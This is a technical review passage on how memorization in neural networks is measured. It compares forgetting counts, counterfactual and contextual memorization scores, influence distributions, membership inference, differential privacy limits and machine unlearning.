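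Unlike a forgetting count, the method also needs extra data. Splitting the training set in two can supply this data, but then only half the examples get scores, and scoring the rest requires swapping the halves and training again. Seedat and colleagues left the method out of their comparison of 13 difficulty scores because it needs the extra data.

Forgetting times are only moderately reproducible. Their Pearson correlation between two random seeds is 0.81, compared with 0.52 for learning times and the 0.89 that Toneva and colleagues reported for forgetting counts. Between network architectures, the correlation for forgetting times is 0.63 overall but 0.85 for the examples forgotten first.

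A network can quickly forget an example even when its label is correct. Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, and the first photographs it forgot included correctly labelled horses against the sky and airplanes on green backgrounds. The network had apparently relied on the background, and the second training strengthened that reliance. Quick forgetting is therefore useful for finding misleading features that a network relies on, but deleting the quickly forgotten photographs would remove the ones that could correct the problem.

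A network does not forget every mislabelled example quickly, either. In artificial data, the network forgot mislabelled examples from rare groups about as slowly as correctly labelled rare ones. If somebody had labelled the hairless cat "dog", half B would contain no other hairless cat to contradict the label.

Systematic errors, such as tigers labelled "cheetah", should cause a similar problem, because half B will contain the same mistake and help to preserve it. Seedat and colleagues found that difficulty scores are generally worse at detecting errors that depend on what the image looks like than at detecting random ones.

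### A forgetting rate called a memorization score

Some later work blurs the difference between forgetting and memorization. In *Data Cartography for Detecting Memorization Hotspots and Guiding Data Interventions*, Patel and Shanbhag (2025) record the loss of text-generating models on each training sequence after every epoch, and count a "forget event" when the loss rises from below a threshold to above it. They call the number of these events, divided by the number of epochs minus one, the "memorization score". Their separate "difficulty score" is the average loss early in training.

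The memorization score doesn't involve a model trained without the sequence. A sequence that the model memorized in the first epoch and never forgot would score 0, while one that it repeatedly partly learned and forgot would score high. The paper describes sequences with a low difficulty score and a high memorization score as "easy but over-memorized", but their losses show only that the model fitted them early and later forgot them.

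Patel and Shanbhag claim to prove a link between their score and a training example's influence, which they approximate by the size of its gradients (how strongly it pushes the weights to change). A sequence that the model never learns is a problem for this claim, since its gradients can be large throughout training while its score is 0. The proof sketch also uses a bound on how a training step on a sequence changes that sequence's loss. For small steps, the bound implies that the loss falls, so it can't describe a forget event, in which the loss rises.

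Their experiments give the score some practical support. They planted unique sequences in the training text of a small language model and tested whether they could extract them. Removing the 5% of sequences with the highest scores lowered the extraction rate from 100% to 40%. But they report no comparison with removing a random 5%, or the 5% with the highest loss.

In a second experiment, GPT-2 Small trained for three epochs. This allows only one forget event, because the loss has to fall below the threshold again before it can rise above it a second time. Every sequence therefore scored either 0 or 0.5, which is a very coarse measure of what the model has memorized.

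### What the count measures

A forgetting count is best read as a measure of how unstable the model's answer to an example was in one training run. A high count means that updates from other examples repeatedly turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This can happen because the example is rare, is mislabelled or has noisy pixels, or because a copy of it has a different label. Oh and colleagues warn that relying on a single measure can also confuse difficulty with membership of a particular subgroup, so they average several scores.

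A low count is just as ambiguous, because the network may have learned the example early, learned it late or never learned it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest also recording the number of correct answers, which would separate the tabby from the dog labelled "cat" with almost no extra computation. Finding out why an example has a high count takes more work, such as a second training run on fresh data or a person looking at the picture.

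## Does a counterfactual score measure memorization or only difficulty?

A counterfactual memorization score is the accuracy on an example of networks that trained on it (IN) minus the accuracy of networks that did not (OUT). Image networks fit nearly all their training examples, so the IN accuracy is usually close to 1 and the score is roughly 1 minus the OUT accuracy. The OUT accuracy depends on how well the other examples predict the label. On this argument, the IN networks add nothing and the score would measure only how hard the example is to predict, which casts doubt on whether it captures anything that a single training run can't show.

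Hardly anyone makes this argument in full. Its pieces come from several groups of researchers, including the people who developed the score.

### The consistency score turned upside down

Feldman and Zhang note that the consistency score of Jiang and colleagues is the same as the OUT term in their own estimator. They write that its value is "typically equal to one minus our memorization estimate".

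Jiang and colleagues describe a narrower connection, in which OUT accuracy corresponds to one point on an example's consistency profile. The profile is the probability that a network classifies the example correctly after training on *n* others, as *n* grows. In their illustration, a generic chair becomes predictable from a small training set, while a throne made of iron stays unpredictable even with a large one. The consistency score averages over the whole profile because scores at a single size bunch together near 0 or 1. The size that best reproduces the averaged ranking also depends on the dataset: 10% of the training set for MNIST, 30% for CIFAR-10, and 40% or 50% for CIFAR-100.

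Even this difference disappears on ImageNet. Computing the whole profile would have taken too many training runs, so Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets, the same number and subset size that Feldman and Zhang used. The ImageNet consistency score is therefore just an OUT accuracy.

Rearranging the definition shows how far the two quantities can differ:

score = (1 − OUT accuracy) − (1 − IN accuracy).

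For each training example, the gap between the memorization score and one minus the consistency score is the IN models' error rate on that example. The average gap over the training set is the training error. If the networks reach 99.5% training accuracy, the average gap is 0.005, which is smaller than the sampling error of many individual estimates. The gap can still be large for a few examples if the training errors are concentrated on them.

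The cat pictures and numbers are invented to illustrate which distinctions remain. The last row shows the blurred cat under a training procedure that never fits it reliably.

| Picture | IN accuracy | OUT accuracy | 1 − OUT accuracy | Memorization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Hairless cat | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Dog labelled "cat" | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
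| Blurred cat, fitted | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Blurred cat, not fitted | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

In the first four rows, the last two columns are identical. The score separates the clear cat from the rest, but so does OUT accuracy alone. The hairless cat and the dog differ by only 0.05, although one label is right and the other is wrong. Feldman's theory predicts this small gap because the learner cannot distinguish useful singletons from worthless outliers.

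The two columns diverge only in the last row. OUT accuracy barely changes, from 0.50 to 0.40, but the score drops from 0.50 to 0.05. That is close to the clear cat's score, even though the clear cat is the easiest picture in the table and this one is hard by any ordinary standard.

### The score as a measure of difficulty

*Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (Liu, Lin and Jaggi, 2021) introduces the score as a way to "estimate the difficulty of training instances". The paper avoids retraining by using turn-over dropout, which gives each training example a fixed random mask that divides the network into two parts. Only one part learns from that example. The other part serves as its OUT model, and the score is the difference between the two parts' losses.

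They gave random labels to 20,000 MNIST digits, and the scores of those digits rose sharply. They conclude that randomly labelled examples are "simply extremely difficult examples". That conclusion goes beyond what the calculation shows. It places wrongly labelled digits at the far end of the same scale as valid but unusual ones, and Maini and colleagues object to confusing the two.

Liu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into easy and difficult subsets of equal size by memorization score, trained a network on one and tested it on the other. Training on the difficult subset also greatly improved accuracy on the easy one, but training on the easy subset hardly helped with the difficult one. Toneva and colleagues had found much the same asymmetry when they split the dataset by forgetting events. Because the two scores are defined so differently but give much the same result, both probably reflect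 a common notion of difficulty in this experiment.

They also computed memorization scores for test images to sort them into easy and difficult ones. A network has not trained on its test images, so it can't have memorized them, and their scores can only reflect difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues similarly write that their language-model score reflects an example's difficulty relative to the other training data. But they wanted the score to pick out rare information, and they don't see this reading as an objection.

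### What the IN models add

Under Feldman's definition, a network memorizes a label when it fits that label even though the other data do not predict it. Being hard to predict is half of this definition, so a counterfactual score should overlap with a measure of unpredictability.

The reply succeeds, within limits. Suppose someone puts the dog labelled "cat" in the test set instead of the training set. The OUT accuracy is still 0.05 and the picture is as hard to predict as before, but no network has stored anything about it. If the dog is in the training set and the networks fit its label, they have stored something. The two cases differ in what the networks have stored, and the consistency score can't show that difference.

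But the reply also implies that once researchers know a network fits every training example, they learn nothing more about individual examples by measuring IN accuracy. A high memorization score on CIFAR-100 then combines a difficulty score with the fact that the network fits the whole dataset, so ranking the photographs by memorization gives the consistency ranking.

Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in a survey of memorization called *SoK*, consider the notion of sample difficulty "arguably ill-defined". A photograph can be hard to fit or hard to predict from the other photographs, and it can be one without the other. The counterfactual score reflects how predictable the photograph is from the others, while a forgetting count reflects how stable the model's fit to it is. The critics' claim that both scores measure "difficulty" is therefore partly true of each, but for different reasons.

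Usynin and colleagues also raise the opposite objection, that researchers too readily use difficulty measures as substitutes for memorization. They point out that none of the usual difficulty measures directly estimates an example's influence on itself. Mislabelled examples are difficult and tend to have high self-influence, but badly taken images, such as the blurred cat that the model did not fit, may be difficult and have little.

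This second reply, that the two quantities differ when networks leave examples unfitted, is strongest for language models. Zhang and colleagues' hardest documents had low counterfactual scores because even the IN models failed on them, whereas a difficulty score would have ranked them highest. The reply is much weaker for image classifiers, because networks rarely leave a CIFAR-100 or ImageNet photograph unfitted, and those datasets supply most of the evidence for the long-tail theory.

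When a change in training procedure changes the score, the score alone doesn't show which of its two terms is responsible. *What Do Larger Image Classifiers Memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) studies knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, network. It reports that distillation tends to reduce memorization while improving generalization, mostly on examples whose memorization scores would otherwise keep increasing with model size. Better test accuracy lowers the average score even if the networks fit every training label as before, so part of the reduction could mean that the labels became easier to predict rather than that the networks stored fewer of them. Reporting the IN and OUT accuracies separately would distinguish the two and require no extra computation, since researchers already compute both.

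### Does the score predict how hard an example is to unlearn?

A better test is whether the counterfactual score predicts something that a plain difficulty score does not. The most developed attempt at this concerns machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of selected training data, the forget set, from a trained model. The ideal result is the model one would get by retraining from scratch on the remaining data, the retain set, which is an OUT model for the whole forget set.

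Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, judge an unlearned model by how closely its accuracy matches the retrained model's:

ToW = (1 − gap on forget set) × (1 − gap on retain set) × (1 − gap on test set).

Each gap is the absolute difference between the two models' accuracies. ToW stands for "tug-of-war", and 1 is a perfect result.

They ranked the training examples by memorization score and made three forget sets of 3,000 examples each: those with the lowest scores, those with the highest, and those with scores closest to 0.5. They did this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50. Most unlearning algorithms did worse as the forget set became more memorized.

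Part of this result follows from the definitions. Without any unlearning, the original model has small gaps on the retain and test sets, and its gap on the forget set is roughly that set's average memorization score. The match is approximate because retraining removes 3,000 examples together, not one at a time. A forget set with an average score of 0.02 gives a ToW of about 0.98, and one with an average of 0.95 gives about 0.05. As expected, the original model did well on the least memorized set and very badly on the most memorized one. The score measures how far an unlearning algorithm has to move the model, so it should predict to some extent how hard unlearning is.

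How well memorization predicts the difficulty of unlearning an example depends on the algorithm. Two methods that train the model to give new labels to the forget set did better on highly memorized examples. These methods greatly reduce accuracy on the forget set. A model retrained without the forget set also gets highly memorized examples wrong, so the relabelling methods match it there. But the retrained model gets barely memorized examples right, because the other data are enough to predict their labels, so the relabelling methods forget too much on those examples.

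Zhao and colleagues also used the score to improve unlearning. They took 1,000 examples from each of the three ranges, grouped them by range, and unlearned one group after another. As a control, they did the same with three random groups. The table gives the ToW on CIFAR-10.

| Method | All at once | Three random groups | Three memorization groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune: train further on the retain set | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
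| L1-sparse: the same, with a penalty that shrinks weights towards zero | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 |
| NegGrad+: also raise the loss on the forget set | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| SalUn: relabel, changing only the most relevant weights | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |

Choosing a different method for each group raised the ToW to 0.965. For the least memorized group, the best method was to do nothing.

The memorization ranking is useful here, but memorization may not be what makes it useful. Zhao and colleagues repeated the work with a proxy based on the model's confidence, which takes less compute because it requires no OUT models. Unlearning again became harder as the proxy indicated more memorization, and the gains from grouping were comparable. *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (2024) examines several proxies and reports performance nearly equal to that of the exact scores. By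 2026 researchers routinely used proxies in place of the exact scores. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses proxies such as the model's confidence, the entropy of its predictions and whether its answer is correct, most of them from Jiang and colleagues' work on the consistency score.

So the unlearning experiments don't separate memorization from difficulty. A test on examples that the network never fitted could. A difficulty score ranks these examples among the hardest, but the counterfactual score implies that there is almost nothing to unlearn, because the original and retrained models both get them wrong. Zhao and colleagues' networks had high accuracy on the whole training set, so their forget sets can't have contained many such examples.

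They identified a second obstacle, which they call entanglement, meaning that the forget set and the retain set lie close together in the network's internal representation. All the algorithms did worse when entanglement was high. All three memorization groups had fairly high entanglement, so sorting by memorization does not remove this problem.

The field's vocabulary makes the confusion worse. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, use Feldman and Zhang's scores to rank forget sets "by difficulty". They seem to mean the difficulty of forgetting, not of learning, and the arithmetic above partly justifies this. But a reader who sees "difficulty measured by memorization" could easily take "difficulty" and "memorization" as synonyms.

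### Contextual memorization

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Memorization Measures and their Implications in Large Language Models*, accept the comparison with a model that never saw the text (the OUT model), but object to using one that has trained for too long. A language model that trains repeatedly on a small dataset eventually overfits, and its loss on unseen text starts to rise. The loss of an overfitted OUT model is therefore a poor estimate of how well a model could have predicted the text without training on it.

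They measure both kinds of memorization with the loss on a string, at each epoch *e*:

counterfactual score = (OUT loss at *e* − IN loss at *e*) / OUT loss at *e*

contextual score = (lowest OUT loss at any epoch − IN loss at *e*) / lowest OUT loss at any epoch

A string counts as memorized from the first epoch at which its score is above 0. The expected score is the average over many datasets drawn from the same source. This counterfactual score differs slightly from Zhang and colleagues' score, which subtracts accuracies without dividing by anything.

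For one string that Ghosh and colleagues plot, counterfactual memorization starts at epoch 4 and contextual memorization at epoch 6. These invented losses reproduce that pattern:

| Epoch | IN loss | OUT loss | Counterfactual score | Contextual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
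| 20 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

At epoch 4, the IN model predicts the string better than the OUT model. But the OUT model is still improving, and it will reach a loss of 1.00 without seeing the string. The IN model does better than a model could from the other strings alone only once its loss falls below 1.00. After epoch 6, the OUT loss rises again, which adds to the counterfactual score but not to the contextual one.

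The inflation is clearer in an extreme case where the IN loss stays at 1.00 while the OUT loss rises from 1.00 to 2.00. The counterfactual score rises from 0 to 0.5, although the IN model predicts the string no better than before, and the contextual score stays at 0.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that contextual memorization is always stricter than counterfactual memorization. It starts at the same epoch or later, and its score is never higher. The lowest OUT loss can't exceed the OUT loss at any epoch, so an IN loss below the lowest OUT loss is also below the current OUT loss. Both scores have the form 1 − (IN loss / threshold), which falls when the threshold falls. The paper's proof also assumes that the IN loss never exceeds the OUT loss at the same epoch, but both results hold without that assumption.

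The criticism applies directly to Zhang and colleagues' experiment. They trained for 60 epochs, although validation accuracy began to fall at around epoch 5, so their OUT models were well past their peak accuracy. The average score on RealNews is about 0.165. If validation accuracy had peaked at, say, 34% before falling to its final 31%, the average score measured against that peak would be about 0.136. They also report that about 59% of RealNews documents had scores that rose consistently throughout training. Some of that rise may come from the OUT models getting worse.

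Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. To learn what one document changed in a model trained for 60 epochs, the right comparison is a model trained for 60 epochs without that document. An overfitted OUT model is appropriate here because the real alternative would have been overfitted too. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures have different purposes, tracing counterfactual memorization to privacy concerns and contextual memorization to the idea that memorizing means overfitting to a single string.

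The contextual threshold has weaknesses too. It uses the best epoch for each string, and those epochs differ, so there may be no single OUT model that reaches all the thresholds. Picking the lowest value from a noisy series also favours epochs that are low by chance, which lowers the threshold and makes memorization look rarer than it is.

Dividing by the loss creates another oddity in both of Ghosh and colleagues' scores. Suppose the loss on a very predictable string falls from 0.02 in the best OUT model to 0.002 in the IN model, while the loss on an unpredictable string falls from 3.0 to 0.3. Both strings get a contextual score of 0.9. The score is therefore no longer nearly identical to difficulty, since hard strings don't score high merely for being hard, but it treats a trivial improvement on an easy string as equal to a large improvement on a hard one.

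### Tests on artificial languages

The true probability of a string of ordinary text is unknown, so Ghosh and colleagues tested the measures on eight artificial languages. Each language is a set of rules that rewrite symbols until only digits or letters remain. A rule might turn one symbol into either "3 1 2" or "1 2 3". If both options are equally likely, the language has high entropy, meaning its strings are varied and hard to guess. If one option has a probability of 95%, some strings turn up far more often than others.

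They fine-tuned 18 open language models, with 0.5 billion to 13 billion weights, for 50 epochs on samples of 16 to 1,024 strings. Besides the counterfactual and contextual measures, they used a simpler one, under which a string counts as memorized when its loss falls below a fixed threshold of 0.2. The table shows the share of training strings memorized under two of the measures at the epoch with the lowest test loss.

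| Measure | High-entropy language | Low-entropy language |
|---|---|---|
| Loss below 0.2 | None | Almost all |
| Contextual memorization | Almost all | A small subset |

The two measures give opposite answers for the same models at the same point in training. In the low-entropy language, a model can reach a low loss on common strings because it has learned the rules, and the fixed threshold wrongly counts these strings as memorized. In the high-entropy language, few strings reach a low loss, but the model predicts the ones it trained on a little better than it would have without training on them.

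The measures also give different results for frequent and rare strings. Ghosh and colleagues compared the most frequent tenth of the strings in a low-entropy language with the least frequent tenth. The fixed threshold classified mainly frequent strings as memorized, while memorization was nearly equal in both groups under the counterfactual and contextual measures. As the training sets grew and test loss fell, memorization rose under the fixed threshold and fell under the other two measures.

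They conclude that a model can't learn a language as well as possible without memorizing some of its strings. The model starts memorizing different strings at different epochs, and test loss is often lowest after it has started memorizing some of them. The evidence supports this for models trained on a small sample for many epochs, but it is much weaker for a large model trained on most of its text only once. A string can also count as "memorized" here when its score is only slightly above 0.

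They then looked at real text, where exact contextual scores would require retraining a large model. They took 10,000 strings that Pythia, an open language model, had reproduced from its training data, and gave the same prompts to OLMo, a model with different training data. OLMo reproduced 52% of the strings with at least 90% accuracy, and did as well as Pythia or better on 39% of them. Many were lists of consecutive dates, numbered variables or standard software licences. Both datasets contain web text, so OLMo may have trained on some of the same strings, and these figures probably overstate how many strings a model could predict without having trained on them.

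### The prior-aware ratio

Tiwari and colleagues consider the counterfactual score sound but too computationally demanding, and they don't claim that it measures difficulty. They instead criticize tests that treat any reproduced text as memorized. Their prior-aware measure counts a suffix as memorized when P(suffix | prefix) exceeds a threshold *m* and the ratio of P(suffix | prefix) to P(suffix), the average probability after random prefixes, exceeds a threshold *n*. They set *m* to 0.01 for suffixes of four tokens and to 0.0001 for suffixes of 50. For each model, they set *n* to the average ratio over suffixes that should be easy for any language model to predict.

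The condition on *m* requires the model to have learned the sequence, so a text that the model never fitted can't count as memorized. A difficulty score has no such requirement. The ratio is lower for suffixes that are common everywhere. For example, the name "Leon Jaworski" after "special prosecutor" has a ratio of 3.0, while a mention of "the Autonomie Club" has a ratio of 3,358.

The correlation of 0.71 that Tiwari and colleagues found between this ratio and the counterfactual score is weaker evidence than it looks. In their experiment the two scores are

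counterfactual = log P(suffix | prefix) in the IN model − log P(suffix | prefix) in the OUT model

prior-aware = log P(suffix | prefix) in the IN model − log P(suffix) in the IN model

The scores share their first term, so they would correlate even if the OUT model's prediction were unrelated to how common the suffix is. If the three distinct terms were independent and varied equally, the correlation would be 0.5. The observed correlation is higher, at 0.71, but the shared term may account for much of it.

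A second experiment controls the data more closely. Tiwari and colleagues put copies of a target sequence into small training sets, together with near-duplicates that shared 20% of its tokens. They varied the mixture in seven steps, from 180 near-duplicates and no exact copies to 60 exact copies and no near-duplicates. The OUT models trained on the near-duplicates but not the exact copies. Averaged over 25 target sequences, both scores rose together as exact copies replaced near-duplicates. A measure of memorization should behave this way, but the experiment changes two things at once. At each step, the model sees the target more often and has fewer near-duplicates to generalize from, so the experiment can't separate their effects on the ratio.

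## Does a low counterfactual score mean that nothing was memorized?

No, because the score measures how much one training example adds to what the model learns from the others. If the training set also contains a copy of the example, leaving out the original changes little, so the score is low even for a text that the model can reproduce word for word.

Suppose that two web pages, A and B, contain the same paragraph with the same private phone number. These invented figures give the probability that a language model completes the number correctly:

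| Pages in the training set | Probability of completing the number |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| Only B | 0.88 |
| Only A | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.00 |

Pages A and B each have a score of 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. Removing both pages lowers the probability by 0.90, far more than the sum of their scores, 0.04.

Training on random halves of the data raises page A's score to about 0.45, because half of its OUT models also lack page B. But each further copy lowers the score, as with Zhang and colleagues' near-duplicates, and with ten copies it is close to 0 again. Contextual memorization, the stricter measure in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, can miss duplicated text too, because its OUT models lack only one copy.

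The score of 0.02 correctly measures what would change if somebody deleted only page A. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish untraining, which removes the effect of particular examples, from unlearning, which removes everything the model learned from examples of that kind. In their illustration, a model that untrains two circles still classifies them correctly, because other circles remain in the data. Likewise, a person who wants the phone number gone from the model has to have both pages removed.

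### Near-duplicates in a fine-tuned language model

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the effect of near-duplicates by planting them. They used GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, and Natural Questions, a collection of questions with answers. Their dataset had 1,500 records:

- 1,000 unique records, each a different question with its answer.
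- 500 records in 100 groups of five. Each group had one question with its true answer and four near-duplicates, in which they replaced one randomly chosen token of the answer with a random one.

They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the model for three epochs, including each record in each copy's training set with a probability of one half. They measured a record's self-influence as the average loss on that record among copies trained without it, minus the average loss among copies trained with it, so the score can exceed 1.

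To test whether a model could reproduce an answer, they gave it the question, had it generate the most probable token at every step, and compared the result with the true answer using BLEU. BLEU calculates the share of words in the generated text that also occur in the true answer, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It combines these shares into one number between 0 and 1, and lowers that number if the generated text is shorter than the true answer.

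| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second-largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The two measures rank the groups in opposite orders. Self-influence is nearly three times as high for unique records, yet the models reproduce almost nothing of those answers. If the loss is the usual average over tokens, a self-influence of 1.410 means that training on a record makes its tokens about four times as probable on average. Even after an improvement that large, the model can still be far from reproducing the answer.

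However, a BLEU of 0.363 is well below the 0.75 minimum that *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) uses to count a text as nearly verbatim. The values vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.313, so some answers are much closer to a copy than others.

In one example with a BLEU of 0.499, the model was asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from. It reproduced a whole sentence about making the fish attractive to American buyers, along with the rejected alternative names. But it credited the name to a John L. L. Smith in the 1960s, when the correct answer is Lee Lantz in 1977. The model had memorized much of the wording but not the person's name or the date, the kind of detail that matters most for privacy.

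The experiment shows that self-influence can be low where reproduction is comparatively high, but this conclusion is limited because the near-duplicates are artificial and all contain the same question. Natural near-duplicates differ in more ways. Still, *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes duplication as a well-established driver of memorization, so duplication has often lowered the scores of the texts that a model is most likely to recite.

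### The distribution of influence

Meeus and colleagues propose looking at how every training record influences a given record, instead of only how that record influences itself. Their 1,000 models provide all 2.25 million of these values.

For a typical unique record, its own influence is the largest, and those of other records spread out well below it, some of them negative. For a record with near-duplicates, the five largest influences come from the record itself and its four variants, and the second-largest averages about 0.4. If the five influences added up, the group would lower the loss by up to 2.0, more than the 1.410 of a unique record. This would explain how each record can have a low score while the group has a strong effect.

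The ratio in the last row of the table, which Meeus and colleagues call the Top-1 Influence Margin, summarizes the distribution in one number. A ratio near 1 means that another record has about as much influence as the record itself. The ratio helps find near-duplicates, but it does not measure how much the model memorized, and it can be near 1 just because all the influences are tiny.

They tested the idea on real photographs by training 1,000 networks on random halves of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. To avoid the problem of tiny influences, they considered only images whose self-influence was above the median. The image with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another image that looks nearly identical had an influence of 0.6681 on it. For each of the next five images, the most influential other image also looked like a near-duplicate. A network can hardly distinguish near-identical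 images, so their influences should be almost equal. These six images don't show how many of CIFAR-10's near-duplicates the ratio would miss.

### Membership inference

The score has a direct connection to privacy through membership inference attacks, which try to guess whether a model trained on a given example. An attack's advantage is

share of training examples it correctly flags − share of other examples it wrongly flags.

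The simplest attack flags an example as training data whenever the network predicts its label. For the dog labelled "cat", with an IN accuracy of 1.00 and an OUT accuracy of 0.05, this attack succeeds on every network that trained on the dog and wrongly flags the dog on 5% of the others. Its advantage is 0.95, which is also the dog's memorization score. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, point out that advantage and memorization score have the same form.

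A high score therefore guarantees that at least one attack works, and Usynin and colleagues note that more memorized examples are typically more vulnerable to privacy attacks. A low score doesn't guarantee safety, because an attacker can use more than the predicted label. Suppose that IN models give a photograph's label a probability of 0.999 and OUT models give it 0.9. Both always answer correctly, so the score is 0, but an attacker can use the difference in confidence to infer whether a model was trained on the photograph.

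Duplicates can also hide how exposed an image is to an attack. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) ran a strong attack of this kind on CIFAR-10, using the networks' confidence. For the five images whose exposure rose most when they removed duplicates from the dataset, removing one or two duplicates of an image raised the attack's advantage on it by 42 percentage points on average.

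However, adding copies does not protect an example. The masking occurs when the copies stay in the training set while the original is left out. If a person's photograph is in the dataset either twice or not at all, the attacker has to distinguish two copies from none, which is easier than distinguishing one copy from none.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the score from above. A training procedure has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets that differ in one example and any set of possible outcomes,

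Pr[outcome with one dataset] ≤ e^ε × Pr[outcome with the other] + δ.

Take "the network classifies the example correctly" as the outcome, and let *p* be the IN accuracy and *q* the OUT accuracy. With a negligible δ, *p* can be at most e^ε × *q*. The same rule applies to wrong answers, so 1 − *q* can be at most e^ε × (1 − *p*). The largest difference that satisfies both conditions is

*p* − *q* = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

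The guarantee covers one example at a time. For a group of *k* copies, ε becomes *k* × ε, which gives these limits on the effect of the whole group:

| ε | One copy | Two copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With ε = 1, no single page can have a score above 0.46, but a phone number that appears on five pages has almost no protection. Kulynych and colleagues similarly point out that one person's data can appear in many documents in web training text, so a guarantee for each document does not cover the person as a whole.

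This formula uses only ε and δ. Kulynych and colleagues get lower limits by using a fuller description of the training procedure. The difference matters for the last row, because values of ε up to 10 are common in deep learning. For the state-level data of the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6, the standard limit on an attacker's advantage is more than 99 percentage points, while theirs is 52.

Low measured scores do not prove differential privacy, because each score concerns one dataset and one outcome, while the guarantee must cover every possible dataset and outcome.

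### Small averages and extraction

A score near 0 can also hide memorization because it is an average over tokens. Suppose a 500-token document contains a ten-token phone number. IN models predict all ten tokens and OUT models predict none, but both predict the rest of the document equally well. Their per-token accuracy differs by only 10/500, or 0.02, although the IN models have memorized the number. Measuring only the sensitive part, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

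The score also averages over training runs. If the model memorizes a text in one run out of twenty, the text's score may be only 0.05, but a company could release the model from that run.

Averages over many texts also hide rare cases. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) found that most scores were near 0 in four languages, with a few high outliers in French. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, which used a reference model for comparison, found that between 0.3% and 1.0% of code samples were memorized nearly verbatim. At that rate, 3,000 to 10,000 functions in a collection of a million would be memorized.

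The reference model in that study had less exposure to the code, but it still produced near-verbatim completions for 1.2% of one set of Python functions, compared with 1.6% for the main model. The reference model may have trained on nearly identical code elsewhere, or the functions may be boilerplate that any good model could complete. We therefore can't tell from the small difference between the models whether the completions were memorized or just predictable.

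*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) separates memorization from predictability by comparing training texts with similar texts that the model never trained on. On Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings from unseen texts about 24% as often as endings from training texts, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was due to predictability. The comparison can also detect memorization of passages that are too unlikely to extract by sampling. For Llama 3.1 70B on books, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ could be evidence of memorization.

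### How scores depend on the rest of the dataset

A low score may not stay low when the rest of the training set changes. Carlini and colleagues used their attack to find the 5,000 most exposed images in CIFAR-10, removed them, and trained new networks on the remaining 45,000. With the false alarm rate fixed at 0.01%, the attack had detected 1.5% of all the training images before the removal, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 less exposed ones. After the removal, it detected 0.6% of those 45,000. They call this the onion effect, because removing one layer of outliers exposes another.

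They also chose ten images that the attack could hardly detect, and for each one removed the 25 training images that masked it most. The attack's average advantage rose from 0.02 to 0.14. These images had seemed safe because similar ones were in the dataset, so deleting one person's data can raise the risk to someone else.

### Memorization that fades and returns

A score also describes a model at one point in its training. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of models, one on ordinary data and one on the same data plus some planted examples. They then continued training both on the ordinary data alone and tested at intervals whether an attack could still detect the planted examples. Forgetting in this sense is different from a forgetting event, because a network can still classify an example correctly after attacks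 can no longer detect that it was trained on that example.

For speech recognition, they planted secret phrases and measured exposure, which is

log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret),

where the model's loss determines the rank. An exposure of 14 means, for example, that the true secret ranks first among 16,384. After 50,000 steps with the secrets in the data, exposure was 14.0. It fell to 5.6 within 10,000 steps without them, which makes the secrets about 330 times as hard to guess, and to about 2 after another 40,000. The level for secrets that the model never trained on is about 1.

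Repeated examples and hard examples faded more slowly. The result for hard examples seems to conflict with Maini and colleagues' finding that networks quickly forget wrong labels during a second training, but the tests differ. A network may stop predicting a wrong label and still give it a higher probability than if it had never trained on that label, and an attack can detect that difference.

Whether an example counts as forgotten also depends on what the attacker knows. In a small experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the entire training set and the order of the mini-batches. The attacker repeated the training step by step with and without the planted examples, and could still identify them with 97% accuracy dozens of epochs later. They acknowledge that a failed attack can't prove that a model has forgotten anything.

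*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) finds the same fading in current training methods. A language model fine-tuned on solutions to coding problems in a fixed order gradually lost its fit to the earlier ones, while a model trained on them in shuffled order did not.

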